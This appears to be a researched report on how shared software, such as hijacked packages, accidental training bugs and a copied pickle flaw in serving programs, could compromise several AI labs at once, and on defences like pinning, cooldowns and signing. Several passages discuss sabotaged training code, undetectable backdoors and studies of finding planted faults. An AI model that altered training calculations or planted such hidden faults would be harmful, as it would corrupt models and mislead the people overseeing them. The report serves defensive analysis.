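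According to Daniel and Michael Han's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), a researcher named Zhaofeng noticed the problem in 2021, but it remained in common libraries until Benjamin Marie rediscovered it in October 2024. The Hans develop Unsloth, a training library that also had the error. They released a fix on 15 October, and by 17 October they had worked with Hugging Face on a fix for its training software. Developers of other frameworks were still working on theirs.

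People found the bug by comparing runs that should have matched. The Hans kept the total batch at 16 examples, split it in different ways, and got a higher loss the more they split it. One popular theory was that rounding errors caused the difference, but other researchers had already found that more precise arithmetic didn't help. When the Hans removed the division from the loss calculation, all the curves matched, which showed that the averaging caused the bug.

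The faulty method had a small but measurable effect on the finished weights. The Hans trained small add-on sets of weights with and without splitting and measured the distance between the results. Rounding alone produced a distance of 0.0068, while the faulty method produced distances of 0.0196 to 0.0286, roughly three to four times as large. The Hans did not report how much worse the resulting models performed.

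The Hans' claim that the error affected "everyone's training" is probably too strong. The error disappears when all the small batches contain the same number of tokens, so a lab that cuts its training text into equal lengths would have seen little or no effect. Their proof that the error always raises the loss assumes that every text has the same total loss. If the shorter texts were easier to predict, the faulty average would be too low.

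This error was accidental. A lab could also have had it without installing any of the affected libraries, because the faulty formula looks correct and the lab's own engineers could have written it. However, each library had to be fixed separately.

### The compiler fault at Anthropic

The XLA fault that degraded Claude's answers in 2025 was also accidental. It occurred while Anthropic was running finished models, so it did not change any weights. It is useful evidence about compilers because Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes how the fault stayed hidden and why the company was slow to find it.

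The model calculated the probabilities of possible next tokens in 16-bit numbers, but XLA by default moved some of the work to more precise 32-bit numbers. Different parts of the program could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and sometimes the most probable token was excluded. Engineers saw an occasional symptom in December 2024 and added a workaround. They removed it on 26 August 2025, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. For about eight months, the workaround had also hidden a separate, deeper fault in the fast method, which XLA compiled incorrectly.

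The fault was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the behaviour depended on which operations ran nearby and whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic undid the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September. It also undid the change for Claude Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the fault there.

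Complaints from users led Anthropic to the problem. Its benchmarks and safety evaluations had missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from a single wrong word. Two other bugs overlapped with this one and confused the pattern of complaints, and Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. Anthropic has since made its evaluations more sensitive and begun running them continuously on the systems that serve customers. InfoQ quotes the commentator Mike Hearn, who thought the company still relied too much on evaluations and too little on ordinary software tests of individual components.

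### Would a lab notice?

Labs would probably notice crude damage to a model, because they test their models throughout training and repeat many experiments. The ByteDance engineers saw at once that their runs were failing, and any lab would investigate a model that performed much worse than expected.

Small losses of quality are harder to detect. In spring 2026, users again complained about Claude, this time in the coding tool Claude Code, and Anthropic traced the complaints to three of its product changes. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company did not at first reproduce the problems in its evaluations or through its staff's use of the tool. One of the changes, an instruction to write shorter answers, had passed several weeks of testing, but a broader set of evaluations later showed that it lowered one score by 3%.

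In both episodes, users could compare Claude with how it had been a few weeks earlier. But if a fault during training made a new model 3% worse than it should have been, nobody would have a fault-free version to compare it with, and the developers might attribute the shortfall to the data or the design.

Repeating a run helps only if something relevant changes, because two runs with the same faulty library contain the same fault. The Hans exposed the averaging error by varying how they split the batch. Training the same model in both PyTorch and JAX would be a stronger check, though it would miss a fault in software that the two frameworks share. Untampered runs also end with slightly different weights because of rounding, so a small difference is hard to interpret. A lab can afford to repeat small experiments but rarely a full-scale training run.

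A backdoor would be even harder to find through evaluation, because it leaves ordinary performance almost unchanged and would show up only if a test happened to include the input that triggers it.

The other way to find a fault is to look for it in the code. *Research sabotage in ML codebases* tested how well people and AI models could find faults planted in machine-learning code. The best AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified the right fault with its first guess in 42% of cases and within its top five guesses in 53%. Human auditors did about as well, with 38% and 54%, but they had only two hours and relied heavily on AI models to understand the code.

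Telling sabotaged code from clean code was also hard. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI model scored 0.77 and the people 0.68. Newer models may do better. When Anthropic went back to a Claude Code bug that had passed several human and automated reviews, Claude Opus 4.7 found it once it had access to all the relevant code, while the older Opus 4.6 did not.

Reviewing one update is easier than searching a whole codebase, and many people read changes to a project like PyTorch. That protection is weaker if the published package differs from the public source code, as it did in the first LiteLLM hijack. People discovered the hijack within hours because the malware crashed a computer. Code that only altered a calculation might not cause a crash.

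An attacker working through a public package would still face the handicap that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov described. Frontier labs write much of their own training code and keep it private, so an outsider would have to guess how the loss is calculated and could not check the result. Stealing credentials requires no such knowledge, which may be one reason the known hijackers did that instead.

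## Does sharing software make labs fail together?

A hijacked package or a faulty compiler can harm a single lab. How often it would harm several labs in the same year depends on how much of each lab's risk comes from causes it shares with the others. Reliability engineers have a simple method for calculating this. For the same risk per lab, shared causes make it far more likely that every lab is harmed at once, but slightly less likely that at least one lab is harmed.

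### The beta-factor model

The beta-factor model splits a component's probability of failure in two. An independent part covers causes that affect only that component, and a shared part covers causes that disable every similar component together. Beta (β) is the shared part as a fraction of the total. If each pump in a plant fails with probability Q, the shared part is βQ and the independent part is (1 − β)Q. The probability that all n pumps fail is then approximately

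βQ + [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ

Adding more pumps quickly shrinks the part in square brackets but leaves βQ unchanged. Beyond two or three pumps, another backup gains almost nothing.

Engineers estimate beta from records of past failures. In the NRC's pump data, shared-cause events made up about 7% of the total. This is only a rough guide to beta, because the count includes partial failures and one event can involve several pumps. Risk assessments of nuclear plants mostly use more detailed models, which give separate probabilities for events that disable two components, three components and so on. AI labs publish no comparable record of their failures, so all the numbers in the example below are invented.

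### Four imaginary labs

Suppose each of four labs has a 5% chance of a serious compromise in any year. If these risks are independent, the chance that all four are seriously compromised in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 6 in a million. The chance that at least one is seriously compromised is 18.5%.

Now suppose that a fifth of each lab's risk comes from a shared cause that always compromises all four labs together. Each year, each lab has a 4% chance of being compromised on its own, and the shared cause has a 1% chance of occurring. All four labs are then compromised in about 1 year in 100, some 1,600 times as often as before. The chance that at least one lab is compromised falls to 15.9%. The average number of compromises a year hardly changes, but more of them happen in the same year.

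Which of the two probabilities matters more depends on the harm. A thief needs only one lab's weights to get a frontier model, so the chance that at least one lab is affected matters more for theft. Sharing software does not raise that chance if each lab's own risk stays the same. The chance that all four are affected matters more for corrupted training, because comparing models can reveal a fault in one lab's model but not a fault they all share.

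The example assumes that a poisoned release reaches every lab, which is too pessimistic for most packages. Suppose each lab has only a 30% chance of taking in a poisoned release, independently of the others. To keep each lab's total risk the same, poisoned releases must then occur in about one year in 30 instead of one in 100. In a year with such a release, each lab has a 32.8% chance of a compromise, including its own 4% risk. The chance that all four are compromised that year is 0.328⁴, or about 1.2%. Because such a release occurs in only about one year in 30, this happens in about 4 years in 10,000.

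| Labs that suffer in a year (invented numbers) | Independent risks | A fifth of the risk shared, all labs struck together | A fifth of the risk shared, each lab struck 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 18.5% | 15.9% | 17.2% |
| Two or more | 1.4% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| All four | 6 in a million | 1 in 100 | 4 in 10,000 |

Staggered updates therefore make a failure of all four labs about 25 times rarer in this example, even though the labs still share the code. They do not make a failure of two or more labs rarer, because the more frequent poisoned releases often hit two labs. The example assumes more frequent poisoned releases only to hold each lab's risk steady. In practice, attackers would not publish more malicious packages because labs had changed their update schedules. If poisoned releases stayed at one year in 100, the 30% figure would cut each lab's risk to 4.3%, the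 chance of two or more failing to 1.3%, and the chance of all four failing to about 1 in 10,000.

A real figure for the 30% would depend on what counts as a lab taking in a release. A machine that installed the newest version of LiteLLM once a day at a random time would have had roughly a one in ten chance of getting a malicious one in March 2026. A lab with twenty such machines would have had a nearly nine in ten chance that at least one of them got one, while any particular training server would probably not have. Labs are therefore likely to fail together through their laptops and build servers, and less likely to through their training clusters.

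The labs' chances of being affected may not be independent either, because automated jobs often start at the same hour and an urgent security notice about a package prompts everyone to update at once.

### Is uniform software dangerous?

The example kept each lab's own risk fixed at 5%. Security experts have long disagreed about whether using the same software as everyone else raises or lowers that risk.

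In 2003 Dan Geer was the main author of a report arguing that "software monocultures" were dangerous and that Microsoft was the largest creator of them. Geer restated the case in *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), an exchange in a security magazine. The chief worry was cascade failure, in which each computer that falls to an attack then attacks others. Cascades spread most easily when all the machines are alike, because the attacker needs only to find the next one. Geer also argued that constant amateur attacks provide cover for professionals, who can practise unnoticed and wait for the right moment. Geer saw a diversity of platforms as the only answer.

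The May 2026 worm in the TanStack packages fits this description quite well. It used each victim's credentials to infect more packages, which was possible because so many developers publish through the same registries with the same tools.

Schneier, another of the report's authors, later identified three flaws in the argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He pointed out that two computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, settings, updates and antivirus programs. The Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million computers out of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1%. In the terms of the example above, the chance that a given machine took in the worm was very low, although the software was nearly universal.

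Schneier also objected that diversity takes money and expertise. One system that experts have secured may be much safer than two that less expert staff maintain. Dave Aucsmith made a similar point in his reply to Geer, noting that airlines standardise their fleets to make them cheaper to buy, operate and maintain, even though flying many types of aircraft would limit the disruption if a design defect grounded one.

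Schneier's last objection was that a choice between two systems provides very little diversity. Mixing them can even reduce security, because an intruder can get into the network through its weakest part.

This objection applies to diversity inside one organisation. Anthropic uses both PyTorch and JAX, so it is exposed to a bad release of either. If two labs each used a single, different framework, each would have only one to defend, and a hijacked framework could harm only one of the labs. Diversity between labs can therefore reduce joint failures without the weakness that Schneier described, but it takes more work, because the labs would share less of the code maintenance.

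Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* reports another objection. The analyst Michael Gartenberg called it a fallacy that a mixture of operating systems would be free of security holes. Of 29 advisories the Computer Emergency Response Team issued in one year, 16 involved Linux or other open-source products. Gartenberg also expected attackers to follow users to any alternative that became popular.

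Attackers might overlook rare software, but defenders also examine it less. Outsiders noticed the October hijack of LiteLLM within 26 minutes, and such quick detection is much less likely for a package that only one company uses. But wide use did not stop the averaging error in training libraries from surviving in popular code until 2024, though a researcher had noticed it in 2021. Security firms scan new releases for malware, and those scans would not catch an incorrect formula.

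Cowan (2003) raised the most useful objection on the question of joint failure in a security mailing list post, *Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness*. Cowan warned against treating security like fault tolerance, which deals with random, independent faults. An intelligent attacker can defeat two different systems with about twice the effort of defeating one, and the defender has to spend about twice as much to run both.

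If Cowan is right, the table's column for independent risks overstates how much diversity can help. An attacker who wanted to get into four labs with four unrelated frameworks would need about four times the work, but the column is calculated as if all four would be breached only by coincidence, in 6 years out of a million. Diversity would still deter a criminal who wants many victims for little work. It would do less against a government with the money and patience to attack each lab in turn.

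### Do separately written programs fail separately?

A lab could go further than choosing a different package and write its own. Its accidental faults might then be independent of other labs' faults. Researchers have tested this directly, because N-version programming, an old method of making software reliable, depends on separately written programs failing independently. In this method, several teams write the same program without consulting one another, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, a majority of them will almost never be wrong together.

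The best-known test is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The instructors told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

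Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed on the same input about ten times as often as chance would predict. Given how often each version failed, chance alone would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Knight and Leveson counted 1,255. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed together.

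About half of the 45 faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round off numbers. Others overlooked one of the possible arrangements of points when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Shared teaching doesn't fully explain these common faults, because all of them appeared in versions from both universities. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make the same mistakes there. They also suggested that testing catches unusual mistakes more easily, leaving the common ones behind.

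Knight and Leveson were cautious about generalizing their result. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, they all solved the same problem, and most of the programmers had little work experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Supporters of the method still attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating its findings.

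Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, they gave the original specification to five coding agents running 23 models and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Where a rule called for the smallest circle containing three points, many programs made the same mistake of using the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

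Using different programming languages did not prevent programs from failing together. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages whose failures the researchers could compare, 81 had both programs fail on exactly the same inputs. Redundancy still helped, since single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs, while groups of three that voted failed on 131.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern on 224 short programming problems. Voting among five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have produced. Groups of programs from a single model achieved less than 30% of that improvement, and groups from different models did better. Programs that failed on different inputs often contained the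 same underlying fault.

These results matter to AI labs because AI now writes much of their code, including many of the kernels for OpenAI's Jalapeño chip. If every lab replaced a shared library with one written by its own model, some faults would probably still coincide. The labs' current models are newer than those in both studies and should make fewer mistakes, but that would not by itself make the remaining errors independent. Ron and colleagues' programs were correct on almost every input, yet two or more of them failed together nearly four times as often as chance would predict.

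In-house code still protects against hijacks, because a malicious release of a public package reaches only those who install it, however similar the in-house code may be. Writing a separate version removes that shared cause of failure completely, but only partly removes the risk that labs make the same honest mistake.

### A flaw copied between serving programs

Programs that look separate may also contain the same code. Serving a large model often takes many processes, sometimes on several machines, that constantly exchange data. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reported that several popular serving programs accepted this data over a network without checking who sent it, and unpacked it with pickle. Someone who could reach the connection might therefore have been able to run code on the server.

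Oligo first found the weakness in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. It then found nearly identical code in vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, SGLang and Modular's Max Server, and the same kind of weakness in Sarathi-Serve, a Microsoft research project. Different companies and volunteers develop these programs, and some of the programs compete. But the vulnerable file in SGLang began with a note that its developers had adapted it from vLLM, and Modular had borrowed code from both. A lab that chose SGLang over vLLM to diversify would still have had the weakness.

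The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) traces the root cause to Meta's framework, but Oligo's evidence does not show that vLLM or NVIDIA took the code from Meta. Oligo does document copying between vLLM, SGLang and Modular. Some developers may have taken the same convenient shortcut independently, as Knight and Leveson's students did. Oligo notes that the documentation rarely warns about the danger, and that code-writing tools such as ChatGPT tend to repeat common examples whether or not they are safe.

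The projects shared a flaw through copied code, but each had to fix it separately. Meta corrected its program in October 2024. Fixes for vLLM and TensorRT-LLM followed in May 2025, and Modular's in June. When Oligo published its report that November, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable. If all these projects had used one library for passing messages, a single update could have protected everyone who installed it, but a hijacked release could also have reached all of those users.

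The flaw would have been serious for a lab, since serving programs hold a model's weights in memory. SGLang's developers list xAI among the program's adopters, but that does not show which version xAI ran or whether outsiders could have reached its servers. Oligo demonstrated the attack on two of the programs and found thousands of connections of this general type open to the internet, some of them clearly on working AI servers, but it named no victims.

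### The incidents since 2022

One bad component can harm several labs only if they all use it in an affected form, install it during the same period, and run it where it can reach something valuable. No public case clearly meets all three conditions with a lab's model weights or training at risk.

| Case | Did several labs use it? | Did they have it at the same time? | Did it lead to weights or training? |
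|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | No lab identified | Unknown | It could have taken SSH keys; no lab reported a loss |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | No lab has confirmed using it, but Mercor, a supplier to several labs, did | One break-in at Mercor was enough | It may have exposed training data and grading criteria |
| Axios, March 2026 | Only OpenAI has confirmed it | Does not apply | It reached a workflow that signed Mac applications |
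| PyTorch Lightning, April 2026 | No lab identified | Unknown | It ran beside PyTorch but took credentials |
| TanStack, May 2026 | OpenAI and Mistral | Yes | Both companies say it stopped short of their models |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | No lab identified | Unknown | It took credentials |
| Averaging error, fixed from October 2024 | Possibly; several libraries had it | Probably, since it lasted for years | It changed weights slightly |
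| Unsafe data handling in serving programs, reported in November 2025 | Possibly; at least six programs had it | Probably, since fixes took months | It could have reached weights; no known victim |

The two accidental flaws at the bottom of the table differ from the hijacks in how long they last. A malicious release is usually available for only hours, so a lab has a good chance of never installing it. An unnoticed flaw stays in place for months or years, so almost every lab that uses the component will have it at the same time. Staggering updates does not help, because the slower labs get no early warning. Accidental flaws may therefore be more likely than hijacks to affect several labs' models at once, though none of the known examples did much damage.

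The TanStack attack met the first two conditions but not the third. OpenAI brought in an outside forensics firm, which makes its assurances somewhat stronger than if it had investigated alone.

Several labs' work was already in one place, so the Mercor breach did not require each lab to install anything. Different frameworks, private copies of packages and staggered updates at the labs would not have prevented the loss. For this kind of exposure, the assumption that a shared cause affects all labs at once may be nearly right.

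CloudSEK estimates that the March attack on LiteLLM affected about 2,500 organisations, but this figure cannot be used to estimate beta because it counts possible recipients rather than losses.

The labs' own notices can't be used to estimate beta either. They describe three infections through shared packages, two at OpenAI and one at Mistral, and two of the three came from the same attack. The list contains only attacks on shared software, so beta can't be taken as two-thirds. An estimate would also need the labs' incidents from phishing, insiders and careless settings, which they seldom publish.

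The TanStack attack allows a crude check on the example's 30%. Of six large developers (OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI), two are known to have been infected, or about a third. That is a minimum, since labs may not announce every infection.

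## What lowers the shared risk?

A lab can limit its exposure to hijacked packages by controlling which versions it installs and when. It has much less control over how other people build and publish those packages, which is where the attacks start. Several of the most useful defences therefore depend on open-source projects and registries adopting them.

### Fixed versions and private mirrors

The simplest defence is pinning, which means accepting only one exact version of each dependency. A lock file does this for a whole program. A good lock file also stores a hash of each package, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, so the installer stops if someone has swapped the file but kept its version number. PyPI warns that pip's "freeze" command, a common way to record versions, does not produce a real lock file because it stores no hashes.

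Programs that pinned LiteLLM to an exact version would not have picked up the malicious releases of March or October, because those releases all had new version numbers. Pinning matters for build tools too. In the Axios attack, OpenAI's signing workflow identified one of its tools by a movable label rather than a hash.

PyPI now also rejects new files for any release more than 14 days old, according to Willison (2026), so an attacker with a stolen password cannot add a malicious file to an old, trusted version.

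Pinned software goes out of date, and someone has to decide when to update it. A team that updates during an attack pins the malicious version and its hash. Still, pinning lets the team control the timing. The SiliconANGLE guest article *How to combat the new threats in open-source libraries* (2026) argues that this gives teams days or weeks to assess a new version.

An internal mirror lets a lab apply such rules in one place. But according to Cloudsmith, which sells package storage, packages often enter a company unchecked and, once stored, are treated as safe indefinitely. A mirror that copied LiteLLM 1.107.0 during its 103 minutes on PyPI could have kept supplying it after the quarantine.

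Pins and mirrors also cover only the software that passes through them. In May 2026, attackers got into around 4,000 of GitHub's internal code repositories after an employee installed a poisoned code-editor extension.

### Waiting before installing

A minimum release age, also called a cooldown, makes an installer ignore any version less than a set number of days old. By Willison's count, most of the main Python and JavaScript installers added this setting between September 2025 and April 2026. In July 2026, GitHub made a three-day wait the default for Dependabot, its tool that automatically proposes dependency updates.

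GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes how an attacker hijacked chalk, debug and about a dozen other npm packages in September 2025. Together the packages had more than 2 billion downloads a week, and the malicious versions were available for about two hours. The table compares the length of several such exposures with a three-day wait.

| Malicious release | Exposure window | Share of a three-day wait | Source |
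|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | About 5 days | About 170% | PyTorch |
| chalk, debug and others, September 2025 | About 2 hours | 3% | GitHub |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | 4% | PyPI |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | 5% | PyPI |
| Mistral's Python package, May 2026 | About 3 hours | 4% | Mistral |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 43 minutes | 2% | Jensen and Wang |

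GitHub chose a three-day cooldown partly because a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026 found that a cooldown could have filtered out most of the malicious releases. The sample favours attacks that were caught quickly, since it cannot include malware that nobody has found. A three-day wait would have ended before anyone caught the torchtriton package.

A cooldown can help even when attackers compromise the build system, although GitHub cautions that it does little in that case. In the TanStack attack and the October hijack of LiteLLM, attackers used the genuine build system, but outsiders still spotted the malware within hours. The bigger limitation is that malicious code could go undetected through a cooldown of several weeks if it stole nothing and only altered a training calculation.

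OpenAI says its minimum release age setting would have blocked the malicious TanStack package, but the setting had not yet reached the two infected devices. If those devices could have installed packages only from a mirror with the same rule, the mirror would have blocked the package anyway.

Settings can also fail without warning. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) describes a repository whose owners used a setting name that Dependabot did not recognise, so the cooldown did not delay any updates. Of 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot, 135 (about 9%) had adopted a cooldown by the end of April 2026, usually of seven days. Nobody has yet measured how many infections these cooldowns prevent.

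Waiting three days to install a new release helps only if someone else finds the malware first. A developer whose computer crashed exposed the March hijack of LiteLLM, and if every developer had been waiting three days, that crash would have come three days later. Security firms that scan new releases as they appear would still find many attacks, so waiting makes a joint infection rarer. But if the labs all wait three days, they will all install the same version on the fourth. To make their infections independent, they would also have to stagger their updates.

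Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* objects that a cooldown delays a maintainer's urgent fix as well as an attacker's release, because it cannot distinguish the two. Dependabot and a similar tool, Renovate, therefore skip the cooldown for security updates. This exemption only works if someone publishes a security advisory, so a fix in an ordinary release without one still has to wait.

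### Why TanStack's valid signatures did not help

TanStack had already adopted trusted publishing, which replaces long-lived publishing passwords with short-lived credentials. Every maintainer also used two-factor authentication, according to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*.

The attackers still got in by placing their own code in a cache, a store of reusable files, that TanStack's release workflow later loaded. The code ran inside the workflow and used its temporary credential to publish packages. Developers quoted by InfoQ (2026) called trusted publishing a double-edged sword, because a compromised workflow can obtain credentials for every package tied to its repository. This probably helps explain how the attackers published versions of 42 packages in six minutes.

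The malicious packages also carried valid provenance, a signed record of which repository and workflow built a package. CybelAngel, a security firm, calls this the first documented case of its kind on npm. The signatures were accurate because TanStack's own workflow had built the packages. But such a signature proves only where a package came from, not whether the workflow used only code that the maintainers had approved. Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* (2026) criticises the common assumption that a package from its real publisher must do what the publisher claims.

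Provenance is more useful against attackers who bypass the build pipeline, as the LiteLLM attackers did in March. According to PyPI, if a project normally publishes through one workflow, users can see when a release did not come from it. LiteLLM had not adopted trusted publishing by then, so its users had no such warning. OpenAI was adding software to check the provenance of new packages at the time of the TanStack attack, but that check alone would probably have passed the malicious versions.

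One remedy is to make a person approve each release. In May 2026 npm introduced staged publishing, in which a new version waits until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. TanStack's attackers would have needed approval for 84 versions. Staged publishing is optional and takes maintainers time. LiteLLM's own approval rule did not stop the October attacker, who could have used a stolen token to remove it. An approval rule that the registry enforces is harder to remove, because control of a project's code repository does not give an attacker control of its registry account.

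### Isolated build machines

A build pipeline is safer if each job runs on a fresh machine that holds only the credentials it needs. This isolation would have kept LiteLLM's publishing passwords from the malicious scanner in March and limited what outsiders could do on PyTorch's build servers in 2023.

Running build jobs on separate machines doesn't isolate them if they still share files, as they did at TanStack. GitHub now prevents less trusted workflows from changing caches that others use. It is also testing a tool that logs a build's network traffic, which could reveal stolen credentials being sent out. Isolation slows builds, because jobs can reuse less of one another's work, and somebody has to maintain it. A lab can isolate its own pipeline but not those of the thousands of projects it depends on.

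### What takes more than one lab

When a registry blocks a malicious package, it protects every lab, including those with no cooldown. PyPI gives extra weight to reports from a pool of trusted security researchers, and enough of these reports trigger an automatic quarantine. PyPI quarantined the malicious Telnyx packages this way, but it took 1 hour 57 minutes from the first report, compared with 1 hour 12 minutes for LiteLLM three days earlier.

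The npm registry was slower to remove TanStack's malicious files. Its rules did not let the maintainers withdraw versions that other packages depended on, so the files stayed downloadable for hours, according to devtake. Since July 2026, npm has scanned new packages before anyone can install them, and it can hold or block suspicious ones. The scan usually takes about five minutes, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026). OpenSourceMalware is sceptical, because npm was already scanning packages when the recent worms spread, and thousands of malicious packages that researchers had reported were still available. The labs also all rely on the same registry scanner, so any malicious package it misses can reach all of them.

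Registries need people to act on the reports. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, and its blog names two security staff, both paid for by Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security. If one lab paid for more staff there, other labs would benefit too, so each lab has a reason to let others pay. A joint fund would avoid that. It could also pay maintainers of small projects deep in the dependency chain, who have no large company supporting them.

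Model signing would extend some of the same protection to model hubs. The publisher signs a model's files with a private key, and the loader checks them against the publisher's public key. If the private key is kept off the hub, an intruder at Hugging Face could not sign altered files, so the loader would detect any changes. The fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter would have lacked OpenAI's signature. But signing would not have stopped the two GGUF models whose owner replaced harmless chat templates with malicious ones, since the owner could have signed both versions. Signing works only if publishers, hubs and loaders all support it, and it has to cover the template and tokenizer as well as the weights.

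Labs can also learn from one another's incidents if they publish enough detail. Ten days after the Axios incident, OpenAI named the two faulty settings behind it, which gave other labs a month to check their own workflows for the same settings before the TanStack attack. Quick private warnings would help more, because a stolen password is most dangerous before its owner knows it was stolen.

Commitments about outside software have limits too. Anthropic's recommendations on it do not bind other labs. Its ASL-3 plans call for records of where software came from, but the malicious TanStack packages carried that kind of record.

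### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

AI models are finding more security flaws than human researchers ever did. OpenAI's agents built working attacks on 948 separate flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most AI servers, for about $1,280 each, according to *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026). OpenAI says the model also patched the flaws, a third of which were already under public discussion, according to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Anthropic and its partners in Project Glasswing, including Nvidia and the Linux Foundation, have found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*.

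The same methods should work on machine-learning software, because its flaws are mostly ordinary ones. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) analysed 295 security advisories for packages related to language models. The most common problems were familiar, such as programs that treat outside text as commands or load saved objects unsafely, and the paper found no weakness specific to language models. Researchers are also building AI tools for this software. *Rise From The Ashes* (2026) applies language models to bugs in deep-learning frameworks, and *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) looks for variants of known flaws, which could help with code that one serving program has copied from another.

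Repairs have gone less well, and some have been incomplete or late. In June 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026) recorded that an earlier security fix in vLLM was incomplete. The fix was meant to stop error messages from revealing details of the server's memory, but some responses still revealed them. An attacker could have combined those details with another flaw to run code. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-4538*, a flaw in PyTorch 2.10.0 became public before the project had responded to an early warning, although only someone with access to the machine could exploit it. Debian, a version of Linux that packages its own copies of PyTorch, still lists several other 2026 flaws as unfixed in those copies. Labs that install PyTorch from PyPI may already have the fixes.

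AI has also added to maintainers' work. One maintainer says they receive 20 to 40 security reports a week, almost all written by AI, with frequent duplicates (Adventures in Nodeland, *Triaging the AI Horde*, 2026). One team's reports rose from 7 to 112 in a month (ThreatCluster, *AI Vulnerabilities Surge as Open Source Security Teams Struggle to Keep Up*, 2026). Participants at a July conference of the CVE Program, which catalogues known flaws, complained of false positives but also credited AI with faster and better-written reports (CVE Program, *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes*, 2026).

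Attackers benefit from the delay because a published fix reveals the flaw it repairs. In November 2026, Google reported that attackers' AI systems had turned security patches into working attacks with no human involved (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that both state hackers and criminal groups are adopting AI. The programmer Anil Madhavapeddy argues that projects need to release fixes faster because AI agents can work even from the small public clues that appear before an official announcement (InfoQ, 2026, *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure*).

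Users of the software often respond to security flaws much more slowly than its developers do. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined projects that use packages from Maven, the main registry for Java. In 445 cases where a project responded only after the flaw was public, a median of 105 days passed before anyone there opened an issue or proposed an update. Once someone had, the project typically applied the fix the same day. A three-day cooldown adds little to that delay, so a lab that wants fixes sooner would gain more from having someone watch for advisories than from dropping the cooldown.
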